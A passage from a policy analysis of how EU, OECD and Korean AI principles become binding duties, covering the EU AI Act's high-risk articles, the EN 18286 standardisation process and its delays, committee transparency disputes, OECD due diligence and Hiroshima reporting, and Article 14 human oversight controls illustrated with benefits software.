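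| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Duties for high-risk systems | Prohibitions and other binding rules | Recitals and voluntary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: human oversight | Article 5: bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities | AI as a tool that serves people and respects their dignity and autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9: risk management. Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Codes that extend the high-risk duties to other systems |
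| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality and governance of data | Article 5: ban on untargeted scraping of facial images. The GDPR also applies | Little beyond recital 27 |
| Transparency | Article 11: technical documentation. Article 12: logs. Article 13: information for deployers. Article 86: explanations for affected persons | Article 50: notices about chatbots, labels on generated content | Little beyond recital 27 |
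| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checks for bias. Article 16: accessibility | Article 5: bans on social scoring and on some biometric categorisation | Diverse design teams and stakeholder participation |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None in Articles 9 to 15 | Energy figures in the documentation of general-purpose models | Environmental sustainability |
| Accountability | Articles 11 and 12 again. Article 17: quality management. Article 27: impact assessment by some deployers. Article 73: incident reports | Article 85: anyone may complain to the authorities | Little beyond recital 27 |

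Although the guidelines were not binding, all but one of their requirements led to at least one binding duty for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires checks for bias, which the Korean ministry left out of its questions for operators. Affected people also have stronger rights than in Korea. Under Article 86, a benefits claimant can ask the office for the main elements of a decision and the AI's role in it, even if a caseworker confirmed the decision.

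The guidelines mainly lost scope when they became law. The expert group addressed everyone who develops or uses AI, while Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. A company whose system is not high-risk can adopt the same duties through a voluntary code of conduct under Article 95, or ignore them.

Some duties also moved to a different party or became optional. The experts wanted someone to assess the effect on fundamental rights before development began. Article 27 instead requires certain deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, to do this before they first use the system. The benefits office would therefore make its assessment after the provider had built the software, and probably after the office had paid for it. Stakeholder participation, which the experts put under fairness, is now something a voluntary code may cover. Similarly,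 the CEN-CENELEC draft on quality management only recommended consulting people about their rights.

The word "dignity" does not appear in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. It appears in several recitals, and dignity is one of the fundamental rights that a provider has to consider in its risk management. But under Article 9 the provider reduces each risk until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. That is a form of balancing, which the expert group had ruled out for dignity.

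The bans in Article 5 are the closest thing in the Act to an absolute protection. A provider cannot defend social scoring by showing that it is accurate or saves money. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, which covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026. None had to wait for a technical standard. Some have exceptions, such as when police use live facial recognition to look for a missing person.

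### How Article 17 became EN 18286

The duties for high-risk systems are another matter. EU product law has divided the work in the same way since 1985. Legislators write broad "essential requirements", and standards bodies supply the technical detail. For the AI Act, only Article 17, on quality management, has gone through the whole procedure so far:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request that lists the legal requirements to cover. It sent one for the AI Act in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the text, and an amended one in June 2025. According to a question-and-answer page by the European Commission, the request covers ten areas, including risk management, datasets, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.
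2. A committee drafts the text. For AI this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts join through the standards body of their own country. They prefer to adopt an international standard if a suitable one exists. For Article 17 the obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management in organisations, but the Commission rejected it because its concept of risk and its overall objective differed from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard.
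3. Commission officials follow the drafting. Seven of them are registered as counsellors to JTC 21. They can explain the law to the experts, but they do not vote or draft. The committee also sends them each draft before the public sees it.
4. The draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies collect comments from interested parties and then vote. A draft needs support from enough countries, and those countries need to represent enough people. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation edits, reports that the quality management draft failed on both counts in January 2026. It had attracted 1,288 comments, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to settle the disputed ones.
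5. National members vote on the revised text, and CEN and CENELEC ratify it. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, they approved this one in June 2026 under the name EN 18286. They had published it by the end of July, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it.
6. The Commission assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the date from which EN 18286 applied as a harmonised standard, under Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

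The last step produces the legal effect. A provider could buy EN 18286 and follow it from July, but the presumption of conformity began only on 14 October. An annex in each cited standard maps its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption covers only what is mapped there. A provider that meets the quality management standard therefore gets no presumption that a caseworker can oversee its software.

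The European Parliament or a member state can also raise a formal objection to a cited standard if it thinks the standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the Commission looks for

The Commission assesses standards with a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. These criteria resemble the ISO/IEC rules on verifiable requirements. Two other criteria are less suited to a law about people's rights.

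Under the checklist, drafters should not interpret the legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably. But Article 14 requires oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", and someone has to decide what that means for a given system before anyone can test it. A threshold such as the 80 per cent in the benefits example would be an interpretation of the law, whoever chose it. The checklist therefore gives drafters a reason to avoid such numbers, although it also discourages them from copying out the article.

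The checklist also calls for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on a company's competence or resources. This makes sense for a toy, which an inspector can test without visiting the factory. Human oversight depends much more on the people involved, and a drafter who follows this rule would have trouble requiring training or a reasonable workload for the caseworker. The Commission doesn't seem to apply the rule rigidly. It cited EN 18286, which is entirely about how a company organises itself, presumably because Article 17 covers the same subject.

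Gornet offers another explanation for vague standards. In her view, standards bodies make many of the value judgments in European AI regulation, at the end of the process, and they avoid the hard ones out of caution. The standards therefore stay general and repeat the ethics charters they were supposed to make precise. She expected this particularly of the AI trustworthiness framework, the group of drafts that covers transparency, human oversight and accuracy.

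Gornet finished her thesis in March 2025, before any of the main drafts had reached public enquiry, so this was a prediction. The quality management draft supports it only in part. Its clause on test limits is much more precise than an ethics charter, but the provider chooses the limits, so the hard judgment has shifted again, from the committee to the provider.

She proposes writing standards for particular uses, where drafters know the technology and the people it affects. A standard for benefits software, for example, could set a numerical limit on wrongly flagged claims. But the EU would need many more standards, and it is having trouble producing a handful.

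### Missed deadlines

The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025, then by August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The timeline lists EN 18286 as the only finished harmonised standard and the rest as still in development.

The table shows the stage of each draft in February 2026, as given in the trade union newsletter, and adds later information on EN 18286 and the human oversight draft. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

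| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | With the Commission before public enquiry, February 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging and transparency | With the Commission before public enquiry, February 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission, February 2026 |
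| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Open for public comment in Germany until 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias; quality of datasets | Under revision in February 2026, due at the Commission by 15 June |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | In enquiry until 10 February 2026 |

In February 2026, human oversight was still part of prEN 18229-1. By the autumn it had a draft of its own.

The delay has several causes. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found basic problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. Gornet's interviews with JTC 21 experts suggest that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of these technical specialists, who were under pressure to deliver good standards quickly. The procedure also takes time because enough national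 bodies have to agree on every text.

Article 41 allows the Commission to write the rules itself, as "common specifications", when standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said that it was concerned about the delay but had no plans to use this power. It explained that standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider using the power if the finished standards did not meet the law.

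### The 2026 amendment

EU legislators postponed companies' duties for high-risk AI systems in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing the missing standards as one of the reasons. For the uses listed in the AI Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

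The Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June, according to a text from the Council of the EU (2026). These dates rule out the 29 May adoption date given by the Parliament's research service. The official title of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) includes the date 8 July, and the Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text with a short introduction.

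Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave Brussels more time. She thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that delaying the requirements does not fix this. People who want strong protection object to the delay because, until December 2027, the provider of the benefits software has no duty under the AI Act to make it possible for a caseworker to oversee it, although the GDPR still applies.

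A reasonable argument for the postponement is that a company without a standard has to work out for itself what "appropriate" oversight means, and an authority may disagree. Large companies can afford the lawyers, but a small company might overspend or leave the market.

The extra time may not be enough. Prickett reported in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* that EN 18286 went out for comment in autumn 2025. It reached the Official Journal about a year later, even though CEN and CENELEC had taken special measures to speed it up. At the same pace, the human oversight standard would arrive around the middle of 2027, leaving providers a few months to redesign their products. Any draft that enters enquiry in 2027 would probably come too late for the December date.

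### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21 is deciding much of what the Act will mean in practice, but it is hard to find out who its members are. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

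The group had already asked the Commission for the documents. The Commission answered that the responsible department did not receive agendas and minutes directly and had nothing showing whom the experts worked for. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it explained that CEN-CENELEC's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Five officials from the unit that supervises the Act can log in to that platform and open the committee's folders, although the Commission does not treat the documents as its own.

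Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the participating bodies, and experts may not reveal other participants' identity or affiliation without consent, unless the official minutes include it.

The best figures on the committee's makeup come from a survey that JTC 21 ran among its members and observers in spring 2025. Of the 195 people eligible, 146 replied. The Commission uses the results to argue that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. The trade union newsletter warns that the replies may not be representative. More than half of the 146 respondents could be as few as 74 people, or 38 per cent of those eligible. The independent experts could also include the consultants whose clients the campaigners want to know about.

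Counting experts may be the wrong way to measure influence. Gornet interviewed JTC 21 experts about how they experience the drafting. Those from large companies tend to work in teams, because their employers can pay for it. Academics and people from civil society struggle to find the time and money, and many of them are frustrated. A survey counts a volunteer and a member of a corporate team as one expert each, but the team can read every draft and attend every meeting. Interviews like these are good evidence of how much work each side can do, but weaker evidence of whose wording ends up in the text. Finding that out would require comparing successive drafts with the comments on them, and outsiders cannot get the drafts.

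Public-interest groups do have some real influence. EU law gives four organisations a recognised role in standardisation, and all of them follow JTC 21:

- Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC credits it with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning.
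- The trade union confederation ETUC has led a task group on inclusiveness since it began in January 2023, and edits the newsletter.
- ECOS, an environmental coalition, mostly monitors the work without joining the technical discussions.

The EU helps fund the standards work of trade union, consumer and environmental groups. The trade union confederation ETUC receives about €366,000 a year on average and the consumer group ANEC about €1.37 million, but this has to cover all their standards work, not just AI. The environmental group ECOS gets €833,000. Its low profile in JTC 21 may simply reflect the AI Act, since environmental well-being is the only requirement in the 2019 guidelines without a corresponding duty in Articles 9 to 15.

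### The replies from the Commission and CEN-CENELEC

The Commission defends a strong role for industry because writing technical specifications takes people who know the technology, and because companies will be the main users of the standards. It also rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Under such a rule, nobody who works for an AI provider could join JTC 21.

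This is a good argument against a conflict-of-interest rule but not against publishing affiliations, because an expert from a large AI company could still draft standards after disclosing their employer. The Commission says only that someone would first have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model.

CEN-CENELEC points to the public enquiry, which is open to all interested parties through the national members. It also says it has done more to inform the public about AI than is usual for other standards, citing a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers.

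Much of the legal dispute is about when the public gains a right to see a standard. In James Elliott Construction (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In 2024, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission reads these rulings narrowly. It argues that a standard has legal effects only after its citation in the Official Journal, so the public has no special claim to see drafts or minutes, and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC commercially. The argument is consistent, but it means that the public gets a right to see the text only after the main choices have been made.

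In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had not taken a position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. She encouraged the Commission to push those bodies to be more open and made several suggestions, which it does not have to follow.

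### Paying to read a standard

Finished standards are also hard to obtain because standards bodies earn money by selling them. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, an online shop's entry for EN 18286, offers the full text only to buyers. Gornet considers this a serious problem for formally voluntary standards that companies often have to follow in practice.

The 2024 ruling should help a lawyer for the benefits claimant get a copy of EN 18286 from the Commission. The Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards that form part of EU law, and by its own reasoning EN 18286 became one of them in October 2026. To influence the human oversight standard, though, the lawyer would have had to find the draft through a national standards body and comment during the enquiry.

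## How the OECD principles reach companies

The OECD's AI principles are free to read, unlike EN 18286, but no company has to follow them. They are part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which member governments adopted on 22 May 2019, a month after the EU's expert group published its guidelines. Korea and most EU countries are OECD members. By 2024, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

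### From "human determination" to "oversight"

Principle 1.2 is the closest of the five principles to what policies mean by "human-centered". Governments revised it in May 2024, along with much of the recommendation, partly because of generative AI. The principle applies to "AI actors", meaning organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including those that operate the system.

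| Part of principle 1.2 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Human-centred values and fairness" | "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", with fairness and privacy added |
| What AI actors should respect | The rule of law, human rights and democratic values | The same, plus human-centred values |
| Examples of these values | Dignity, freedom, autonomy, equality, privacy, fairness, diversity, social justice and workers' rights | The same, plus action against misinformation that AI amplifies |
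| Safeguards | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse |
| Limit on the safeguards | Suited to the context and the state of the art | The same |

The phrase "human-centred" moved from the heading into the text, where it is one of several items. Two years later, Korea instead made human-centeredness the name of a principle.

The change from "determination" to "oversight" in the safeguards could matter more. "Determination" suggests that a person settles the question, while "oversight" also allows a system to decide by itself as someone watches. A benefits office that let software suspend payments and had a supervisor check a sample of cases each week could reasonably claim to have oversight, but it would be hard to call that human determination. The OECD does not mention this change in its summary of the revision. The drafters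 may simply have wanted to match the EU, whose expert group had called its first requirement "human agency and oversight".

Other parts of the 2024 text are closer to product features. Under the safety principle, people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Under the transparency principle, AI actors should give people harmed by a system enough information to challenge its output. This covers the benefits claimant as well as the office, whereas Korea's Article 34 does not clearly cover both.

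The OECD adopted the principles as a recommendation, which does not bind its members as a decision would. It describes recommendations as a political commitment that governments are expected to "do their best" to implement. After five years, the OECD reviewed the principles and concluded that they were a useful reference for national policymaking. This suggests that they influenced governments, though the evidence comes from the OECD itself. The principles affect companies only when someone turns them into something more specific.

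### One definition of AI, with local changes

The clearest case is the definition of an AI system, which the OECD revised in November 2023. The current version covers any machine-based system that uses its input to infer what outputs to produce. These outputs, such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or generated content, can influence physical or virtual environments. A system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

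In Article 3 of the AI Act, EU legislators defined an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD. They explained in recital 12 that the definition should stay close to the work of international organisations and should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

The Korean Act defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgment. It defines an AI system as a system based on AI that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions for a given goal, with varying degrees of autonomy and adaptability. The Act seems to combine the OECD's old and new definitions. It keeps the phrase "real and virtual environments", although the OECD had replaced "real" with "physical" a year earlier, and it covers generated content in a separate definition.

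These words determine whether a company has any duties at all. If a vendor trains a model on old fraud cases and sells it to the benefits office, the model infers its outputs and is an AI system under all three texts. If the office's own staff write a rule that flags anyone who changes address twice in a year, the software infers nothing, so the AI Act would not apply to it. The Korean Act probably would not either, though a claimant could still lose a payment because of the rule.

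The OECD principles and the AI Act share little other vocabulary. A note to the OECD's guidance for companies explains that, in the principles, deploying a system means making it available for use. The vendor therefore "deploys" the benefits software under the OECD principles, but under the AI Act the vendor is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer.

### Due diligence for one human-rights risk

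When governments revised the principles in 2024, they asked an OECD committee for practical guidance. According to the OECD, an expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, unions and civil society did the preparatory work. Two committees approved the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 26 January 2026, and the OECD published it on 19 February (law firm Freshfields; Petterson, *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*).

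Due diligence here means finding, preventing and accounting for harm connected with a company's business. The guidance applies the OECD's voluntary guidelines for multinational companies to AI. It covers suppliers of data, computing power and money; companies that develop or operate AI systems; and companies in any industry that use them.

Suppose that the benefits software wrongly flags people from one ethnic minority more often than others. This is close to an example that the OECD uses, in which biased recommendations in a welfare system lead a government to cancel aid for thousands of families. Applied to the vendor, the six steps look like this:

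1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management. The vendor commits to the OECD principles, makes senior managers responsible for due diligence, and sets thresholds for low, medium and high risk. It involves workers and trade unions in writing the policies, and tells the benefits office what it expects of customers.
2. Identify and assess possible harm. The vendor keeps a register of its AI systems and sees that this one affects access to an essential public service, which is among the OECD's examples of high-risk uses. It then reviews the test data, looks at how caseworkers will use and oversee the flags, and consults claimants or groups that represent them.
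3. Stop, prevent or reduce the harm. The vendor checks the training data for wrong labels and missing groups. It provides explanations that claimants can use to challenge a flag, along with ways to appeal, override the system and switch it off. It can also release the software gradually. If biased flags are already stopping payments, the vendor should end its part in that, though the OECD accepts a roadmap where a government service is hard to halt.
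4. Track the results. The vendor tests the software in conditions like those in the office, records the test sets and measures, and consults affected communities about whether it has improved. It could, for instance, compare wrong flags by ethnic group every quarter.
5. Communicate. The vendor publishes the main risks it found, how it ranked them, what it did and by when. It may keep trade secrets, but claimants should get the information that concerns them in a form they can use.
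6. Provide a remedy or help with one. The aim is to put claimants in the position they would have been in without the harm. That could mean back payments, compensation, an apology, or withdrawing the software.

What the vendor should do depends on how it judges its connection to the harm in step 2. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop and help remedy it. A company that is only "directly linked" to harm, through a customer or supplier, should use its influence on whoever is responsible.

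The OECD illustrates the difference with a company that sells software for monitoring workers. A customer with a record of illegal union busting uses the software to find and dismiss workers organising a union. The seller has contributed to the harm, because the intended use was likely to cause it, the safeguards were poor, and the customer's record was a warning. If a university instead gets the software for a productivity study and then secretly monitors its staff, the OECD does not consider the seller to have substantially facilitated the harm. By this reasoning, a vendor that knew about the biased flags and sold the software anyway would probably be contributing to the harm.

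The vendor also has to decide which risks to deal with first. The OECD's criteria are how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how far it can be undone, and how likely it is. In the benefits case, wrongly suspended payments could be rated low risk on the Korean ministry's model form. Under the OECD's criteria, the thousands of affected families would count even if each payment was small. But the OECD gives no scores or cut-off points, and asks only that companies show a credible process for setting priorities.

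### Links to other frameworks

For each step, the OECD lists related provisions in other frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the G7's code of conduct. The table shows the OECD's entries for the two laws and for NIST's framework.

| OECD step | EU AI Act | Korean AI Basic Act | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Policies and management | Articles 9 and 17 | Article 34 | Govern |
| 2. Identify and assess | Articles 9 and 55 | Articles 32, 33 and 35 | Govern, Map |
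| 3. Stop, prevent, reduce | Articles 9, 50 and 55 | Articles 31, 32 and 34 | Map, Manage |
| 4. Track | Articles 9, 55, 60 and 72 | Articles 32 and 34 | Measure |
| 5. Communicate | Articles 13, 53 and 55 | Articles 28 and 31 | Manage |
| 6. Remedy | None listed | None listed | None listed |

A vendor selling in both Korea and the EU could use the table to organise one set of files, but the OECD warns that related provisions are not equivalent and that companies should not rely on the guidance as a "blueprint for compliance". The table leaves out Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, even though the OECD's own advice covers overriding and switching off a system. A vendor that followed only the table would therefore miss that article.

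The OECD argues that its framework fills gaps in the others on consulting affected people and on remedy. The empty last row supports this, though it slightly overstates the gap. The AI Act gives people a right to complain to authorities and, in some cases, to an explanation, and the Korean ministry's notice calls for a compensation plan. But none of these would restore the claimant's payment on its own.

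Anyone who thinks a multinational company has ignored the guidelines can complain to a National Contact Point, an office that each participating government runs. It offers mediation, must publish a final statement and may make recommendations, but it cannot fine the company. A complaint may still be worth trying for a Korean claimant who has no rights against the vendor under Article 34. The Korean Commercial Arbitration Board serves as the secretariat of Korea's contact point. The claimant might have trouble if the vendor operated only in Korea, because the guidelines are for multinationals, although the OECD deliberately does not define that term precisely.

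### Reports under the Hiroshima code

The guidance does not require companies to file anything with the OECD, but a separate scheme invites them to. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The OECD opened a reporting framework for the code on 7 February 2025, with questions based on its 11 actions, such as assessing risks and sharing information about incidents.

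By the end of November 2026, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* listed 60 reports from organisations in 11 countries, 25 from 2025 and 35 from October and November 2026. French organisations filed ten of the 2026 reports, Japanese ones eight, American ones seven and Canadian ones four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. No Chinese developer is on the list. The two Korean organisations listed are a private school and a company called By My Side Labs. Kakao and Naver, Korea's big internet companies, are not on the list.

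The increase in 2026 followed a simpler second version of the framework, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. When this version launched in May, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report. By the end of November, fewer than half of them had a 2026 report on the list, and Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank were among those without one. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so some may still report.

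The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analyses the first 20 submissions. Companies described how they identify and manage risks, govern their AI work, label generated content, and conduct safety research. Many used adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail (OECD, 2025). The companies' methods for finding and evaluating risks varied widely.

It is much harder to tell whether reporting changed anything. The OECD saw signs of a "cultural shift towards voluntary transparency", and participants told it that the exercise helped them internally, for example with coordination. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also notes these internal benefits. But these were 20 volunteers describing themselves, and no study seems to compare companies' practices before and after they reported.

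The due diligence guidance includes one measured change, though it is linked to pressure from investors. Since 2022, a group of investors has approached 44 companies that had no public AI principles. By 2023, 14 more companies had announced principles, bringing the total to 47 of the 150 companies in a benchmark of large digital firms. There was no comparison group, so the investors may not have caused the increase, and a company can publish principles without changing a product.

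### What voluntary reporting is worth

The main objection to the Hiroshima reports is that nobody checks them. The OECD publishes each one in full without reviewing or verifying it, and organisations alone are responsible for its accuracy. Readers would therefore struggle to tell an honest report from a flattering one. Taking part does not certify that a company follows the code.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had lobbied for stronger text, made a related complaint about the due diligence guidance. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it was disappointed that the final version "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". The OECD chose not to prescribe which risks matter most, so that the guidance would not become outdated. The benefits vendor is therefore free to put its effort into privacy or energy use and look at discrimination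 last. The OECD's examples of biased welfare decisions and its advice to consult affected people make that choice harder to defend, but the vendor faces no penalty for it.

The case for common terms is mostly practical. The OECD argues that the number of AI frameworks has made compliance more complex, because jurisdictions define risk management differently. A vendor with one definition of an AI system and one set of risk management steps can reuse much of its compliance work when it enters another market. Standard questions also help outsiders such as journalists and benefits offices. If two vendors answer the same question about testing for bias, an outsider can see which gave a specific answer and ask the other why it did not.

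That is a good reason to keep the framework, but to trust the answers, an outsider would need the test results or an auditor who had seen them. The OECD could learn somewhat more from its next review, which will draw on reports submitted by 1 September 2026. At least 15 organisations have now reported in both years, so the OECD can check whether their descriptions of their own practices have changed.

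## Human oversight as a set of product controls

Article 14 turns "people stay in charge" into product features more directly than any other article of the AI Act, but the OECD's table for companies leaves it out. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* by Langer, Lazar and Baum points out that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce rules on human involvement in AI decisions, but that these rules are less specific than Article 14. The features Article 14 requires are easy to inspect, but they do not prove that the person overseeing the system notices mistakes.

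### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, a provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Because this duty concerns the product, the vendor of the benefits software could not meet it just by writing in the manual that caseworkers are responsible for the result.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This covers both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and particularly the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight therefore supplements good data and an accurate model, and a vendor should not leave caseworkers to catch errors that better training data would have prevented.

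Under paragraph 3, the measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The benefits vendor might build a screen that shows the records behind each flag and advise the office to give each caseworker no more than 40 claims a day. The vendor cannot enforce that limit, and Article 26 does not cap workloads. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an overview by the German engineering association VDE, explains that Article 26 requires the office to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

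Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do. The functions in the table are illustrations for the benefits software.

| Ability under paragraph 4 | A possible product function | What a demonstration would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and spot anomalies | A page with error rates by type of claim, and a warning when the number of flags jumps | Whether caseworkers understand the page |
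| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A practice mode with deliberate errors | Whether awareness changes what they do |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The reasons for each flag, and a note on what the score means | Whether someone still reads a score of 80 as an 80 per cent chance of fraud |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to decide without the score, a "reject" button and a way to restart a payment | Whether managers discourage rejections |
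| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop control that halts new flags and cancels pending suspensions | Whether anyone would dare to press it |

The wording on automation bias is weaker than it may look, because the provider only has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output. A caseworker could know about this tendency and still over-rely on the output, for example by confirming four hundred flags a day.

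The Spanish agency AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system produces some wrong outputs on purpose. In its example, a system for granting aid proposes an amount out of line with a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right amount. AESIA wants the provider to make this mode available only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a wrong decision. The deployer would use it before launch and when training staff. AESIA also wants the system to record both its proposal and the official's decision, so the office could later count how often officials disagreed with the software.

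Paragraph 5 is the only one that specifies how many people must check a system's output. It applies to remote biometric identification, which typically means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could deprive someone of their liberty.

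### Approving every decision or watching the system

AESIA distinguishes between a person who validates each action before it takes effect ("human in the loop") and one who can reverse actions afterwards ("human on the loop"). For high-risk systems it usually recommends validation, even when there are many decisions, because harm to someone's rights can be hard to undo.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It treats a person who must approve every output as part of the decision process, and an overseer as someone outside that process who monitors the system and can intervene. As under Korea's privacy law, adding an approver could take a decision outside the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions. An overseer may protect people better than an approver would.

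Both arguments apply to the benefits office. A caseworker who approves every suspension will get tired, but a supervisor who only looks at the results may not find a mistake until the claimant has missed a rent payment. I doubt either would work well alone. The office could let caseworkers decide and have someone else monitor patterns in their decisions, such as how often they reject flags and for which claimants.

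### What the draft standard covers

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, should eventually set out how providers can meet these paragraphs. DIN sells the text from €105.20, and only the table of contents is free. It shows how the drafters divided the subject, but not what any clause requires.

The main part begins with risk management. The headings for the provider's work cover identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", and selecting and documenting measures. The timeframe matters because people cannot stop something that happens faster than they can read. A caseworker might have days to look at a flagged claim, while a bank that blocks card payments has less than a second. Separate headings cover cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and overload and conflict.

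DIN's table of contents then lists three categories of oversight measure. In the ordinary sense of the words, they would look something like this in the benefits office:

- Retrospective review: a supervisor checks a sample of last week's suspensions.
- Alert-triggered intervention: the software warns someone when the number of flags doubles overnight, and that person decides whether to pause it.
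- Continuous monitoring: someone watches the system the whole time it is running, as in a control room.

Each has a weakness. Retrospective review comes too late for harm that the office can't undo, alerts depend on the software detecting its own problems, and people who watch a screen all day lose concentration. A provider would have to choose based on how quickly the harm occurs and whether anyone can reverse it.

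The drafters also give a separate clause to each of four functions that the Act mentions but does not define: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. A caseworker disregards a flag by deciding the claim without it, overrides it by recording a different decision, and reverses it by restarting a payment that has already stopped. These actions need different software, because a "reject" button doesn't help a claimant whose payment stopped yesterday. Reversing the suspension properly would also mean paying the arrears.

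A safe state is harder to define. If the benefits software halts, payments could either continue or stop until someone reviews them. Continuing them is safer for claimants but riskier for the budget. Since Article 14 is about health, safety and fundamental rights, the provider should normally let payments continue.

The draft has two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. Both begin on page 21, as does the next topic, so any testing requirements take up less than a page. The five clauses on biometric identification, on pages 24 to 26, cover technical means of preventing unreviewed matches, the review process, the independence of reviewers, documentation and reviewers' competence.

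A separate international document, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, was open for comment until February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). Its title describes it only as "guidance" on human oversight.

### The Korean supervision duty

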